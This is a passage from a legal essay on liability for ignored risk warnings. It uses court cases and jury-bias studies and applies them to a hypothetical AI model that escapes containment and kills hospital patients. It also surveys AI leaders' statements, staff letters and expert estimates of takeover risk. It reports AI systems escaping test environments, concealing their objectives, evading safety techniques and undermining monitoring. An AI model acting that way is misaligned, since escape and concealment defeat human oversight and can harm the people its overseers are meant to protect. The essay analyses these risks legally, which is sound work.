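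In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. He blamed them for failing to analyse the risk properly, rather than for failing to predict the earthquake, and for ignoring a 1995 paper that treated a major earthquake in L'Aquila by 2015 as a certainty. He also found that they had uncritically joined a "media operation" ordered by the head of the agency, as Physics World reports.

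An appeal court cleared the scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015). The scientists' lawyers had argued that nobody had shown a clear causal link (*Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, Scientific American).

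The 1995 paper turned out to be right, but courts find such general warnings hard to use. Its twenty-year forecast was a good reason to strengthen buildings, which the commission could not have done in six days, but no reason to evacuate the city in one particular week. De Bernardinis's mistake was easier to identify, because he could have avoided it by describing the uncertainty as the scientists had.

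### Which warnings weigh most

| Case | Warning and who received it | How specific it was | What the leaders did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | Failed test and an engineer's comment, to a BP manager on the rig | Very: the well was not sealed | Explained it away and carried on | BP 67 per cent at fault; no punitive damages under the local rule |
| Mariana | Seepage, cracking and wet tailings, at a dam half-owned by BHP | Moderately: signs of instability, no date or probability | Kept raising the dam | BHP liable both without fault and for fault |
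| Ford Pinto | Crash tests, to Ford's engineers and managers | Very: the tank, the speed and the fixes | Sold the car and postponed fixes | Ford liable, with $3.5 million in punitive damages |
| Titan | Employee's report and outside experts' letter, to the chief executive | Report very specific, letter general | Fired the employee and kept diving | Coast Guard blames the company and its chief executive |
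| L'Aquila | Scientists' cautious view, to a senior official | Low: a possibility | Told the public there was no danger | Official convicted, scientists cleared |

The clearest pattern is that courts that found fault could usually point to a cheap precaution the defendant had not taken, such as repeating a test, writing an analysis or fitting $15 worth of parts. TEPCO's former executives, by contrast, escaped liability when judges decided that the precaution in question was closing a power station. Mariana complicates the pattern a little, because a proper analysis would have led to an expensive halt in raising the dam, but O'Farrell found that the carelessness lay in going ahead without the analysis. The hospital families would therefore do well to start with the cheapest steps the chief executive could have taken, and argue about the $300 million delay afterwards.

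Courts also seem to give more weight to specific warnings. The Deepwater Horizon findings are the best evidence, because the same judge was assessing the same well on the same evening, and his findings became harsher as the signal became clearer. But precision alone is not enough. TEPCO's estimate was precise to a tenth of a metre, but it was a calculation that depended on a disputed assumption, whereas BP had a measurement with only one credible explanation.

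This matters for how a safety team writes a warning. The memo's 2 per cent is a forecast, and an executive can reasonably ask where it came from. If the team had also reported that the model escaped its test environment in two of forty attempts, and the chief executive had replied that the environment must have been badly configured, a court could compare her reply to the bladder effect explanation. Her explanation might be correct, but she would need to have someone check it before the release.

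There is less support for the idea that a warning must be recent. Hafle's comment came minutes before the disaster, but Ford ran its crash tests before the Pinto went on sale, and the jury still punished the company. An old warning can be worse for a defendant, who has had longer to act on it. It loses force mainly when circumstances have changed, for example if the developer has retrained the model and the old test results no longer apply.

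The evidence that public reassurance makes matters worse comes almost entirely from L'Aquila, where the courts cleared the scientists and convicted the official who had spoken to the public. That was a single criminal case under Italian law, but the reasoning applies more widely. A reassurance can change what people do, so it can be a cause of harm as well as evidence of a careless attitude. If our chief executive had told hospitals that the model could not affect their networks, and they had dropped a safeguard as a result, the families could cite a second careless act. A vague remark in an interview that AI is safe would matter much less unless someone had relied on it.

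These comparisons rest on a skewed sample, because the courts saw these warnings only after a disaster. Suppose 1,000 companies each received a memo like the one in the hospital case, and the 2 per cent figure was accurate. About 20 of them would have a disaster, and their memos would look right in court. The other 980 memos would probably stay in the companies' files. If the safety teams habitually exaggerated and the true chance was 1 in 1,000, about one company would have a disaster, and its memo would look just as prescient.

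The disaster is still some evidence that the team judged the risk accurately. Jurors who began by thinking the team was equally likely to have been accurate or to have exaggerated should afterwards be about 95 per cent sure that it was accurate, because a disaster is 20 times as likely in that case. But the chief executive had to decide before the disaster, when even odds between the two possibilities implied a risk of about 1 per cent. Her lawyers would want jurors to see every warning the team had given, including those that came to nothing, and the families would want to know how many of those had been near misses.

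## How jurors and judges react to ignored risk estimates

Jurors in the hospital case would have to judge the chief executive's decision as it looked when she made it, although they would know that four hundred people had died. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, usually by describing the same decision to two groups and telling only one of them how it turned out.

### The same decision before and after an accident

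Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city deciding whether to pay a drawbridge operator through the winter, when no boats ran. Ice or a loose barge might lodge under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the students were told to favour the precaution only if they thought the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent.

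The city's own disaster commission had written a memo that described the danger and recommended considering a winter operator. One of the commission's engineers testified about the memo, and the commission's chairman then dismissed the engineer as "overzealous".

Of the 25 students who heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, 6 (24%) would have hired the operator. The other 51 heard it as a trial after a flood, and 29 of them (57%) found the city liable for not hiring one.

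The participants were students who decided alone, and nobody told them that the plaintiff has the burden of proof, an instruction that might have helped the city. Kamin and Rachlinski also accept that the planning group may have been the biased one, because people may underestimate the risk of a harm that has not yet happened. The experiment shows that the two groups differed, but not which group judged the risk more accurately.

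Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, studied punishment instead of compensation. Jury-eligible participants watched a video about a railway company that was contesting a federal safety order to stop running trains on a dangerous stretch of track. A third decided whether the company should have to obey the order. The rest learned that the trains had kept running, which was legal because the order had not yet taken effect, and that an accident had then damaged a river and nearby property. They decided whether the company should pay punitive damages.

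Hastie and Viscusi, in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, gave figures from the railway experiment and put the same case to a group of state judges:

| Case | Who decided | Against the defendant before an accident | Against the defendant after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| City drawbridge | 76 students | 24% | 57% |
| Railway | 277 mock jurors | 33% | 67% |
| Railway | 95 state judges | 15% | 25% |

Only a third of the mock jurors thought the track dangerous enough to keep it closed, but two-thirds would have awarded punitive damages against the company for keeping it open. These answers are odd because punitive damages require much worse conduct than carelessness.

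The amount of damage made almost no difference to whether participants favoured punishment. About two-thirds did, whether they were told the accident had cost $24 million or $240,000. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million, nearly ten times the smaller loss. Participants who favoured punishment in the $240,000 case may reasonably have had worse accidents in mind, but they were clearly not applying the Hand formula to the actual loss.

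### Whether judges do better

Hastie and Viscusi's data only weakly support their conclusion that judges resist hindsight better than jurors. Judges and jurors who knew of the accident both put its probability at almost twice the estimates of those who didn't. The share of judges who decided against the railway rose by two-thirds, and the share of jurors doubled. The increase among judges was not statistically significant, but Hastie and Viscusi concede that it almost certainly would have been in a larger sample.

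The judges were also about to attend a course in law and economics, so they may have been unusually comfortable weighing safety against cost. None of them would punish the railway unless the repair was worth more than 3.6 times its cost on their own estimate of the risk. Our developer would do well before such judges, since its four-month delay was worth about a third of its cost if we count only the four hundred deaths.

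Exxon, which was fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for part of this research. The law professor Richard Lempert criticised it in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*. According to Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, he obtained the raw data and found that they did not show judges to be less susceptible to hindsight bias than jurors. Lempert also objected that some participants had answered as ordinary citizens and not as jurors. Hastie, Schkade and Payne had deliberately varied the role, and found slightly smaller hindsight effects among those acting as jurors.

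Judges have shown hindsight bias too. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave a questionnaire to 167 federal magistrate judges. In one problem, the judges read about an appeal, were told one of three possible results, and chose which result had been most likely beforehand. They tended to pick the one they had been given. That problem did not involve negligence, but Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016), in *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, asked judges about negligence in a criminal case and found the same bias. A developer that waived a jury would avoid some of the risk of hindsight bias, but probably not most of it.

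### When the odds are already on paper

The students in the drawbridge experiment had to estimate the chance of a flood themselves. Jurors in the hospital case would have the memo's 2 per cent, which might reduce the effect of hindsight. Applied to the four hundred deaths alone, the Hand formula requires the delay only if the chance of disaster was above about 5.8 per cent ($300 million divided by $5.2 billion). If hindsight doubled the jurors' estimate, as it roughly did in the railway experiment, they would put the chance at 4 per cent, and the chief executive would still not be negligent under the formula.

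But people also think worse of a decision that ends badly even when they know what the odds were. Baron and Hershey described this effect, called outcome bias, in 1988 after an experiment with 20 people. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each person read only one version of a medical decision, and the study found the bias again. A jury that accepted every figure in the chief executive's defence could still judge her decision bad because of how it ended.

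Showing people both a good and a bad outcome can reduce the effect. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, which concerns people who change their minds partway through a crime, the outcome's influence on blame fell by half when participants judged the lucky and unlucky versions together, though the outcome still affected how much punishment they wanted. Jurors normally see only the unlucky version, so the defence might ask how they would have judged the same release if the model had run for a year without trouble.

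According to *Finding Error*, a juror can rationally treat an accident as evidence that the defendant should have expected it, if the defendant was in a position to know the risk and now has a reason not to be fully frank. *Hindsight Evidence* says courts handle such evidence "in a scattershot fashion".

This reasoning can favour a company that writes its estimates down. If a developer had no record of its thinking, jurors could reasonably infer from the outbreak that its leaders had probably known more than they admitted. A developer with an honest estimate of one in 100,000, written before the release, could rebut that inference. A written record would hurt our chief executive, because it would show jurors directly what the executive knew.

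### Punishing a company for doing the sums

The economist Kip Viscusi thinks jurors penalise companies for weighing safety against cost at all. For *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) he gave 489 jury-eligible citizens a written account of a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits. A sound analysis showing that the improvement was not worth its cost did not make people less likely to award punitive damages. In a working-paper abstract, Viscusi wrote that such analyses made awards more frequent, but the published version supports the safer conclusion that they did not help the company.

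More surprisingly, Viscusi also found that people awarded more money when the manufacturer placed a higher value on each life, as government agencies do. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains that jurors want to send a message by exceeding the company's own figure. If the company valued a life at $1 million, an award of $2 million might seem enough, but if it valued a life at $7 million, a juror might choose $10 million.

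In experiments for *Punitive Damages: How Jurors Fail to Promote Efficiency* (Viscusi, 2002), awards also varied with how the company's analysis was described. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun thought the original result was unsurprising after the public anger over the Pinto memo.

Some real verdicts look similar. A six-year-old boy died in 1994 when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. According to Viscusi, a better latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. A federal appeals court threw out that award in 2001. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion against General Motors over burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because of an internal analysis of fuel fires. The trial judge cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

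Jurors in an earlier GM case, *Moseley*, repeatedly told interviewers that the company had known about the risk. The same complaint would apply to our chief executive, though she never put a price on anyone's life. She rejected the estimate because she thought it was wrong, whereas the companies in Viscusi's experiments accepted that a risk existed and decided it was too expensive to remove. If her finance department had written a memo weighing $300 million in sales against four hundred patients, her case would be much closer to the ones he studied.

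### The temptation to write nothing

If a written estimate is the best evidence against a company, its leaders may prefer not to have one. GM went as far as giving employees a list of words to avoid in writing, including "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and "safety", according to an investigation it commissioned in 2014 into a faulty ignition switch. For years, some of its cars had the switch, which could turn the engine off while the car was moving, and GM eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths. The investigation also described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done and nobody intended to do it.

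Viscusi suspects that GM learned these habits from its punitive damages cases. The investigators did not explain where the habits came from, so his explanation is a plausible guess, and he had been making the argument for fifteen years. He notes that in 2007 GM estimated the cost of a recall at about $100 million, but he found no evidence that anyone estimated the lives it would save. He values those lives at $1.14 billion, based on the 124 deaths. Nobody had that death count in 2007, so his estimate relies partly on hindsight, but at $9.2 million a life, preventing just 11 deaths would have justified the recall.

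Staying silent about a danger can lead to both fines and criminal charges. GM paid a $35 million fine for failing to report the defect, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to test their products in proportion to the danger. By that standard, a developer would be careless simply for never testing how its model might escape. California's SB 53 goes further for the largest developers, requiring them to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, although a summary could probably leave out an unfavorable numerical estimate.

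Courts can also treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court described a wilfully blind defendant as one who believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An executive who told her safety team to stop putting numbers in memos because she expected them to be bad might fit that description, but one who never thought to ask for numbers would not.

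**Limits on secrecy.** A chief executive might ask for the estimate through the company's lawyers, hoping to keep it confidential. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that lawyer-client privilege can cover what employees tell company lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the families' lawyers could still question the head of the safety team under oath about what the tests showed.

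Copying a lawyer into an engineering memo does not make it privileged. Courts look at why people wrote the memo, and a request for a four-month delay is mainly a business question. A company also usually cannot tell jurors that a confidential review proves it was careful while refusing to hand over the review. Privilege is therefore less useful to companies that did careful work and want to show it.

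Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the relevant documents. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Until it has reason to expect a lawsuit, a company can generally delete messages on a routine schedule, so our chief executive could lawfully have set her chats with the safety team to disappear after a week. This is the largest gap in the rules, but it is narrower in practice because the team's members would remember the warning and could testify about it. A jury might find their testimony more damaging than a dry memo.

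**Later repairs.** Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless. California has a similar rule, and both aim to avoid discouraging repairs. If our developer rebuilt its containment after the outbreak, the families could not present the new system as an admission of fault, but they could use it to show that better containment was possible if the company denied that. The rule would not cover changes made before the outbreak, such as after a near miss, and many courts do not apply it to a company's own investigation of what went wrong.

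American law therefore protects repairs made after an accident better than warnings written before one. Viscusi would correct this by keeping a company's cost-benefit analysis out of court if the safety measure's costs exceeded its benefits under the values that government agencies use. If the benefits exceeded the costs and the company still rejected the measure, the jury would see the analysis.

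The proposal suits car parts, for which companies can count past accidents. For AI, a judge would have to settle the main questions of the trial, the probability and size of a catastrophe, before deciding whether jurors could see the analysis. A developer could also get the protection by leaving the worst outcomes out of its analysis.

### What a real trial would add

None of these experiments involved an AI system, and they were far simpler than a trial. Vidmar, a law professor who had helped draft a Supreme Court brief opposing the Exxon-funded researchers' conclusions, examined their materials sentence by sentence. In one experiment with more than 3,000 people, the trial summary he examined had 13 sentences, 2 of which gave the manufacturer's side. In another, participants set punitive damages after hearing the plaintiff's request and nothing from the defence.

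Vidmar's criticism matters most for the size of awards, since other researchers found that mock jurors awarded less when the defence suggested a lower figure. It applies less to the drawbridge experiment, where both sides called witnesses and the planning group heard nearly the same evidence as the other group. A bias in the materials would have affected both groups, so it cannot easily explain the gap between them.

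The effect of deliberation is less clear. *Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002), a book based on experiments with more than 600 mock juries, reports a "severity shift", in which groups chose higher awards than their members had chosen alone. Stephan Landsman and colleagues used a more realistic trial, a two-and-a-half-hour video with actors as the lawyers and judge. According to Vidmar, their results suggested that juries would award less than individuals would, at least when one trial covered all the issues. Perhaps deliberation strengthens whichever side the evidence already favours, so a jury would become harsher after hearing only the family's side but might not after also hearing a good defence.

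Records of real verdicts suggest that juries use punitive damages sparingly in ordinary cases. Vidmar and a colleague found that Florida juries awarded them in only about 23 cases a year between 1989 and 1998, typically in amounts smaller than the compensation. But juries make most of the very large awards. In *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform*, Hersch and Viscusi identified 63 awards of at least $100 million and found that juries had made 95 per cent of them. Using a 1996 survey of state courts, they also found that juries were more likely than judges to award punitive damages, although Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues had studied large counties in the same year and found no substantial difference. A catastrophe caused by AI would belong with the rare enormous cases. Companies have the most to fear from these, but researchers have the least evidence about them.

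Judges could try to reduce hindsight bias by warning jurors about it. In the drawbridge experiment, the judge told some of the students that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning had no visible effect, as 56 per cent of those who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of those who did not. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports much more success with an instruction given before the trial. Timing alone does not easily explain the difference, since Kamin and Rachlinski also gave part of their warning at the start. They suspected that hearing a warning is not enough, and suggested a verdict form on which jurors would write down how else things might have gone.

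Another remedy is to split the trial, so that jurors decide whether the company was careless before they hear about the victims' injuries. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (Greene, 2021) describes experiments in which the severity of an injury influenced mock jurors' view of who was at fault. Some studies also suggest that juries blame defendants less in split trials. But jurors in a split trial would still know that the harm happened, and Kamin and Rachlinski knew of no court that had divided a trial to keep the accident itself from jurors. After an outbreak in eleven states, a judge would struggle to find twelve people who had not heard of it. The judge could keep the families' testimony out of the first phase, but jurors would still see the memo, which predicted deaths in hospitals.

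## What AI company leaders have been warned of

The hospital memo is invented, but the leaders of frontier AI developers have received many warnings and issued many of them themselves. A jury in a real case could see that record. Most of the public warnings describe a danger but don't specify a particular model or remedy.

### What the leaders have said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it.

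Plaintiffs' lawyers have begun to collect executives' remarks about AI catastrophe. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups, quotes Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would appear in the meantime. It also quotes SpaceX head Elon Musk, who once compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". A jury might take Altman's remark as a dark joke, and neither remark shows what either man should have done differently before a particular release.

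Amodei has been more exact, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its officers and directors have to sign such a filing, as *The State of AI* points out, so they could hardly claim later that they had not been warned.

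Anthropic's filing is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors can sue over a serious risk that a company leaves out, so lawyers list almost every risk. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. Its narrower passages are more useful to a plaintiff. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". A plaintiff's lawyer could ask what the company did about that before its next release.

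### What the staff have said

Employees see test results that outsiders do not. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes a letter about the dangers of advanced AI that current and former staff of the two companies published in June 2024. Two years later, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw a real risk that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signers.

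Those signatures show awareness of the risk, but the signatories also said they were carrying on because competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. The defence would quote that explanation to justify their decision to continue.

Jacob Coxon, who helped train models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

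Bloomberg's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution" the same month and expected AI systems to be able to improve themselves before long. Altman publicly praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits. If OpenAI later went ahead without such limits, Altman could not say he had never heard of the idea, though he could say that it depended on other companies agreeing.

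David Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, resigned and warned in October 2026 that the company's controls fell short of what he thought necessary (Xinhua, 2026, *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足*). He wanted several layers of protection, as in aviation or nuclear power, so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster. He would be a strong witness in a case like ours, where the families would mainly want to know what he had told his managers while he still worked there.

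The other came from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired. Their letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that researchers were losing the ability to monitor frontier models by reading their written reasoning. They asked OpenAI not to adopt any development that would weaken monitoring further while it relied on monitoring for safety. The letter is much closer to the hospital memo than a petition is, because the three knew the work, addressed people responsible for safety and named a precaution. If OpenAI then moved to a design that was harder to monitor, and a model later caused a disaster by hiding its plans, the letter would be important evidence.

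The broadest report of staff concern, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Several feared executives would choose profit over safety.

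OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, that it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. These are reasonable answers, and a documented delay would be good evidence of care. The report would carry little weight in court, because a judge would not let anonymous sources prove what happened, but plaintiffs' lawyers could use it to decide which documents to demand.

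### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's affiliated nonprofit, and sits on its safety committee. In November 2026, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and nobody could stop them. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*.

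A week later he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

In the same interview, Christiano made a narrower argument that could matter more in court. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. He said unsophisticated intruders had recently gained enough access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their work on algorithms. He thought better security would take at least some months and perhaps a year. If a thief later used stolen methods to build something that killed people, the victims could argue that Christiano had identified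 the weakness, proposed a remedy and roughly estimated how long it would take. He admitted that few people share his view, which a defendant would emphasize.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, contains a similar warning, of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The complaint attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees, while AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control* attributes the same words to Christiano. Both could be right, since he used to work there and others may have joined him in the warning. But the state would want to establish who wrote the sentence and when, because a warning from someone on the safety committee is much stronger evidence of what the people in charge had heard than one from a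 former employee.

### Findings about particular models

The most specific public warnings come from the companies' own tests. The companies publish many of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, dangers and safeguards. They also promise to add safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called thresholds.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. Two months later OpenAI took the same kind of precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

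Decisions like these help a defendant because each company wrote down a doubt and took a precaution. The same written doubt would be very damaging if the company had released the model without the safeguards, or had quietly removed them later to please customers.

Some findings reach the public only through investigators. According to the California complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Without the total number of tests, it is hard to judge from this how likely a serious accident was, since 80 failures in a thousand tests would be alarming but 80 in ten million might not be. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents, which a jury would need to tell the trivial ones from the dangerous ones.

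### How far the experts disagree

A leader accused of ignoring these warnings could call experts who reject them. The estimates differ enormously:

| Who | What they estimated | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No date | 5% |
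| Dario Amodei | AI destroys humanity | No date | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |

The first two rows come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Hubinger's figure is more than 26 times theirs, even though his covers one decade and theirs covers almost eight, but they made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the source of the 2023 figure. Other respondents to the survey, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a higher median answer of 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes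 it, so the wording affected the answers, and a defence lawyer could use this to challenge the figure.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. AI has caused no past extinctions to count, and no accepted theory gives a way to calculate the chance of one, so in their view the figures only express feelings as numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they added that AI will spread through the economy slowly, and that people can control it with familiar measures such as monitoring and limits on access. The State of AI gives a more cynical reason for doubt, that talk of extinction has helped Anthropic stand out from its competitors.

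Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found that part of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. But 78 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

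The sceptics' argument about numbers still seems strong for extinction, but it has become much weaker for loss of control because the companies can now count real incidents, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. An executive who relied on Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 had a reasonable case for trusting familiar safeguards, but by December 2026 she would have to explain why those safeguards had failed so often.

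### Does a stated risk prove recklessness?

Our chief executive's best defence to recklessness was that she honestly thought the 2 per cent figure was nonsense. A leader who has publicly put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent has given up much of that defence, but could still argue that the estimate was for a different risk from the one in the warning.

Suppose our chief executive had once told an interviewer that AI had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity within ten years. The families would say that she could hardly dismiss her own team's 2 per cent as alarmist. But her figure covered every company for a decade. If the industry released 12 major models a year and each carried the same risk, the risk from one release would be

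1 − 0.9<sup>1/120</sup> ≈ 0.0009

or about 1 in 1,140. She could believe that and still think 2 per cent was more than 20 times too high for her own model. The families would answer that smaller disasters are surely more common than extinction, so anyone who accepted a 1 in 1,140 chance of the worst outcome should have expected something like the hospital outbreak much more often.

Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustified. The usual justification is that a less careful company would otherwise build advanced AI first. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, give another in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that the aim of giving people more power over their lives is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A jury might accept either argument as a reason to build AI at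 all, but neither is a reason a company could not wait four months before one release.

A leader's stated probability of catastrophe therefore helps a plaintiff mainly with the mental element, and only when the plaintiff also has evidence about the particular decision. It helps less with punitive damages in California, which require despicable conduct as well as conscious disregard. A leader who warned the public, paid for safety research and sometimes delayed releases may have been wrong to go ahead, but would not look indifferent.

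### Notice, admission or care

A plaintiff can use a published warning to prove **notice**, meaning that the leaders had heard of the danger. For that purpose it does not matter who wrote the warning or whether it was correct, so Coxon's post and the fired researchers' letter would both qualify if the leaders had read them.

It can also be an **admission**, which jurors may treat as evidence that the danger was real. Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true, but they make an exception for the opposing party's own words. In federal court, the exception covers what employees say about their work while they still have the job, which would probably include Hubinger's reply to Coxon. California's rule is narrower and generally requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company on the subject. Coxon wrote as he was leaving, so he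 would probably have to testify in person. Admitting a danger is not the same as admitting carelessness, just as a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation carries a 10 per cent risk does not admit to operating carelessly.

Whether a warning also counts as taking care depends on who can use it. The surgeon's patient, once told of the risk, can refuse the operation. The hospital patients had nothing to refuse, and a remark about human extinction would not have told their hospitals what to do. A system card reporting that the model had tried to spread to other machines would have been more useful, because a hospital's computer staff could have kept the model off their network. The cheapest precaution may be to send the finding to whoever can act on it, as Justice Kusano suggested about the Fukushima calculation.

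California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Leaders who decide to stop talking about risk may keep their estimates private, but an executive who believed the risk was 10 per cent and told the public it was negligible could break the law.

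### Protection for people who warn

SB 53 also bars a developer from punishing some employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the statute. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

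The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports and responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director does not go to that person. The quarterly requirement is probably the rule that helps future victims most, because it leaves a dated record that officers and directors received the warning.

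The protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably would not have covered Coxon, whose job was training models. Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but releasing a dangerous model may not break any specific law. Federal law protects staff of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report suspected fraud on shareholders. It would protect an Anthropic employee who reported that the prospectus understated a danger, but not one who reported only that the danger existed.

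SB 53 does not protect people who take their concerns to journalists or independent researchers, which matters for the three researchers OpenAI fired. Their letter suggests the dispute was partly about contact with outside safety organisations, which they say was part of their jobs and allowed by company rules at the time. They feared the firings would make former colleagues afraid to speak. Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

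If the researchers are right about the effect on their colleagues, OpenAI's files will contain fewer warnings, and future victims will find it harder to prove what its leaders knew. But the firings could also hurt the company in court, because a jury that heard about them might doubt an executive who testified that nobody on the safety team had objected.

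## When executives are personally liable

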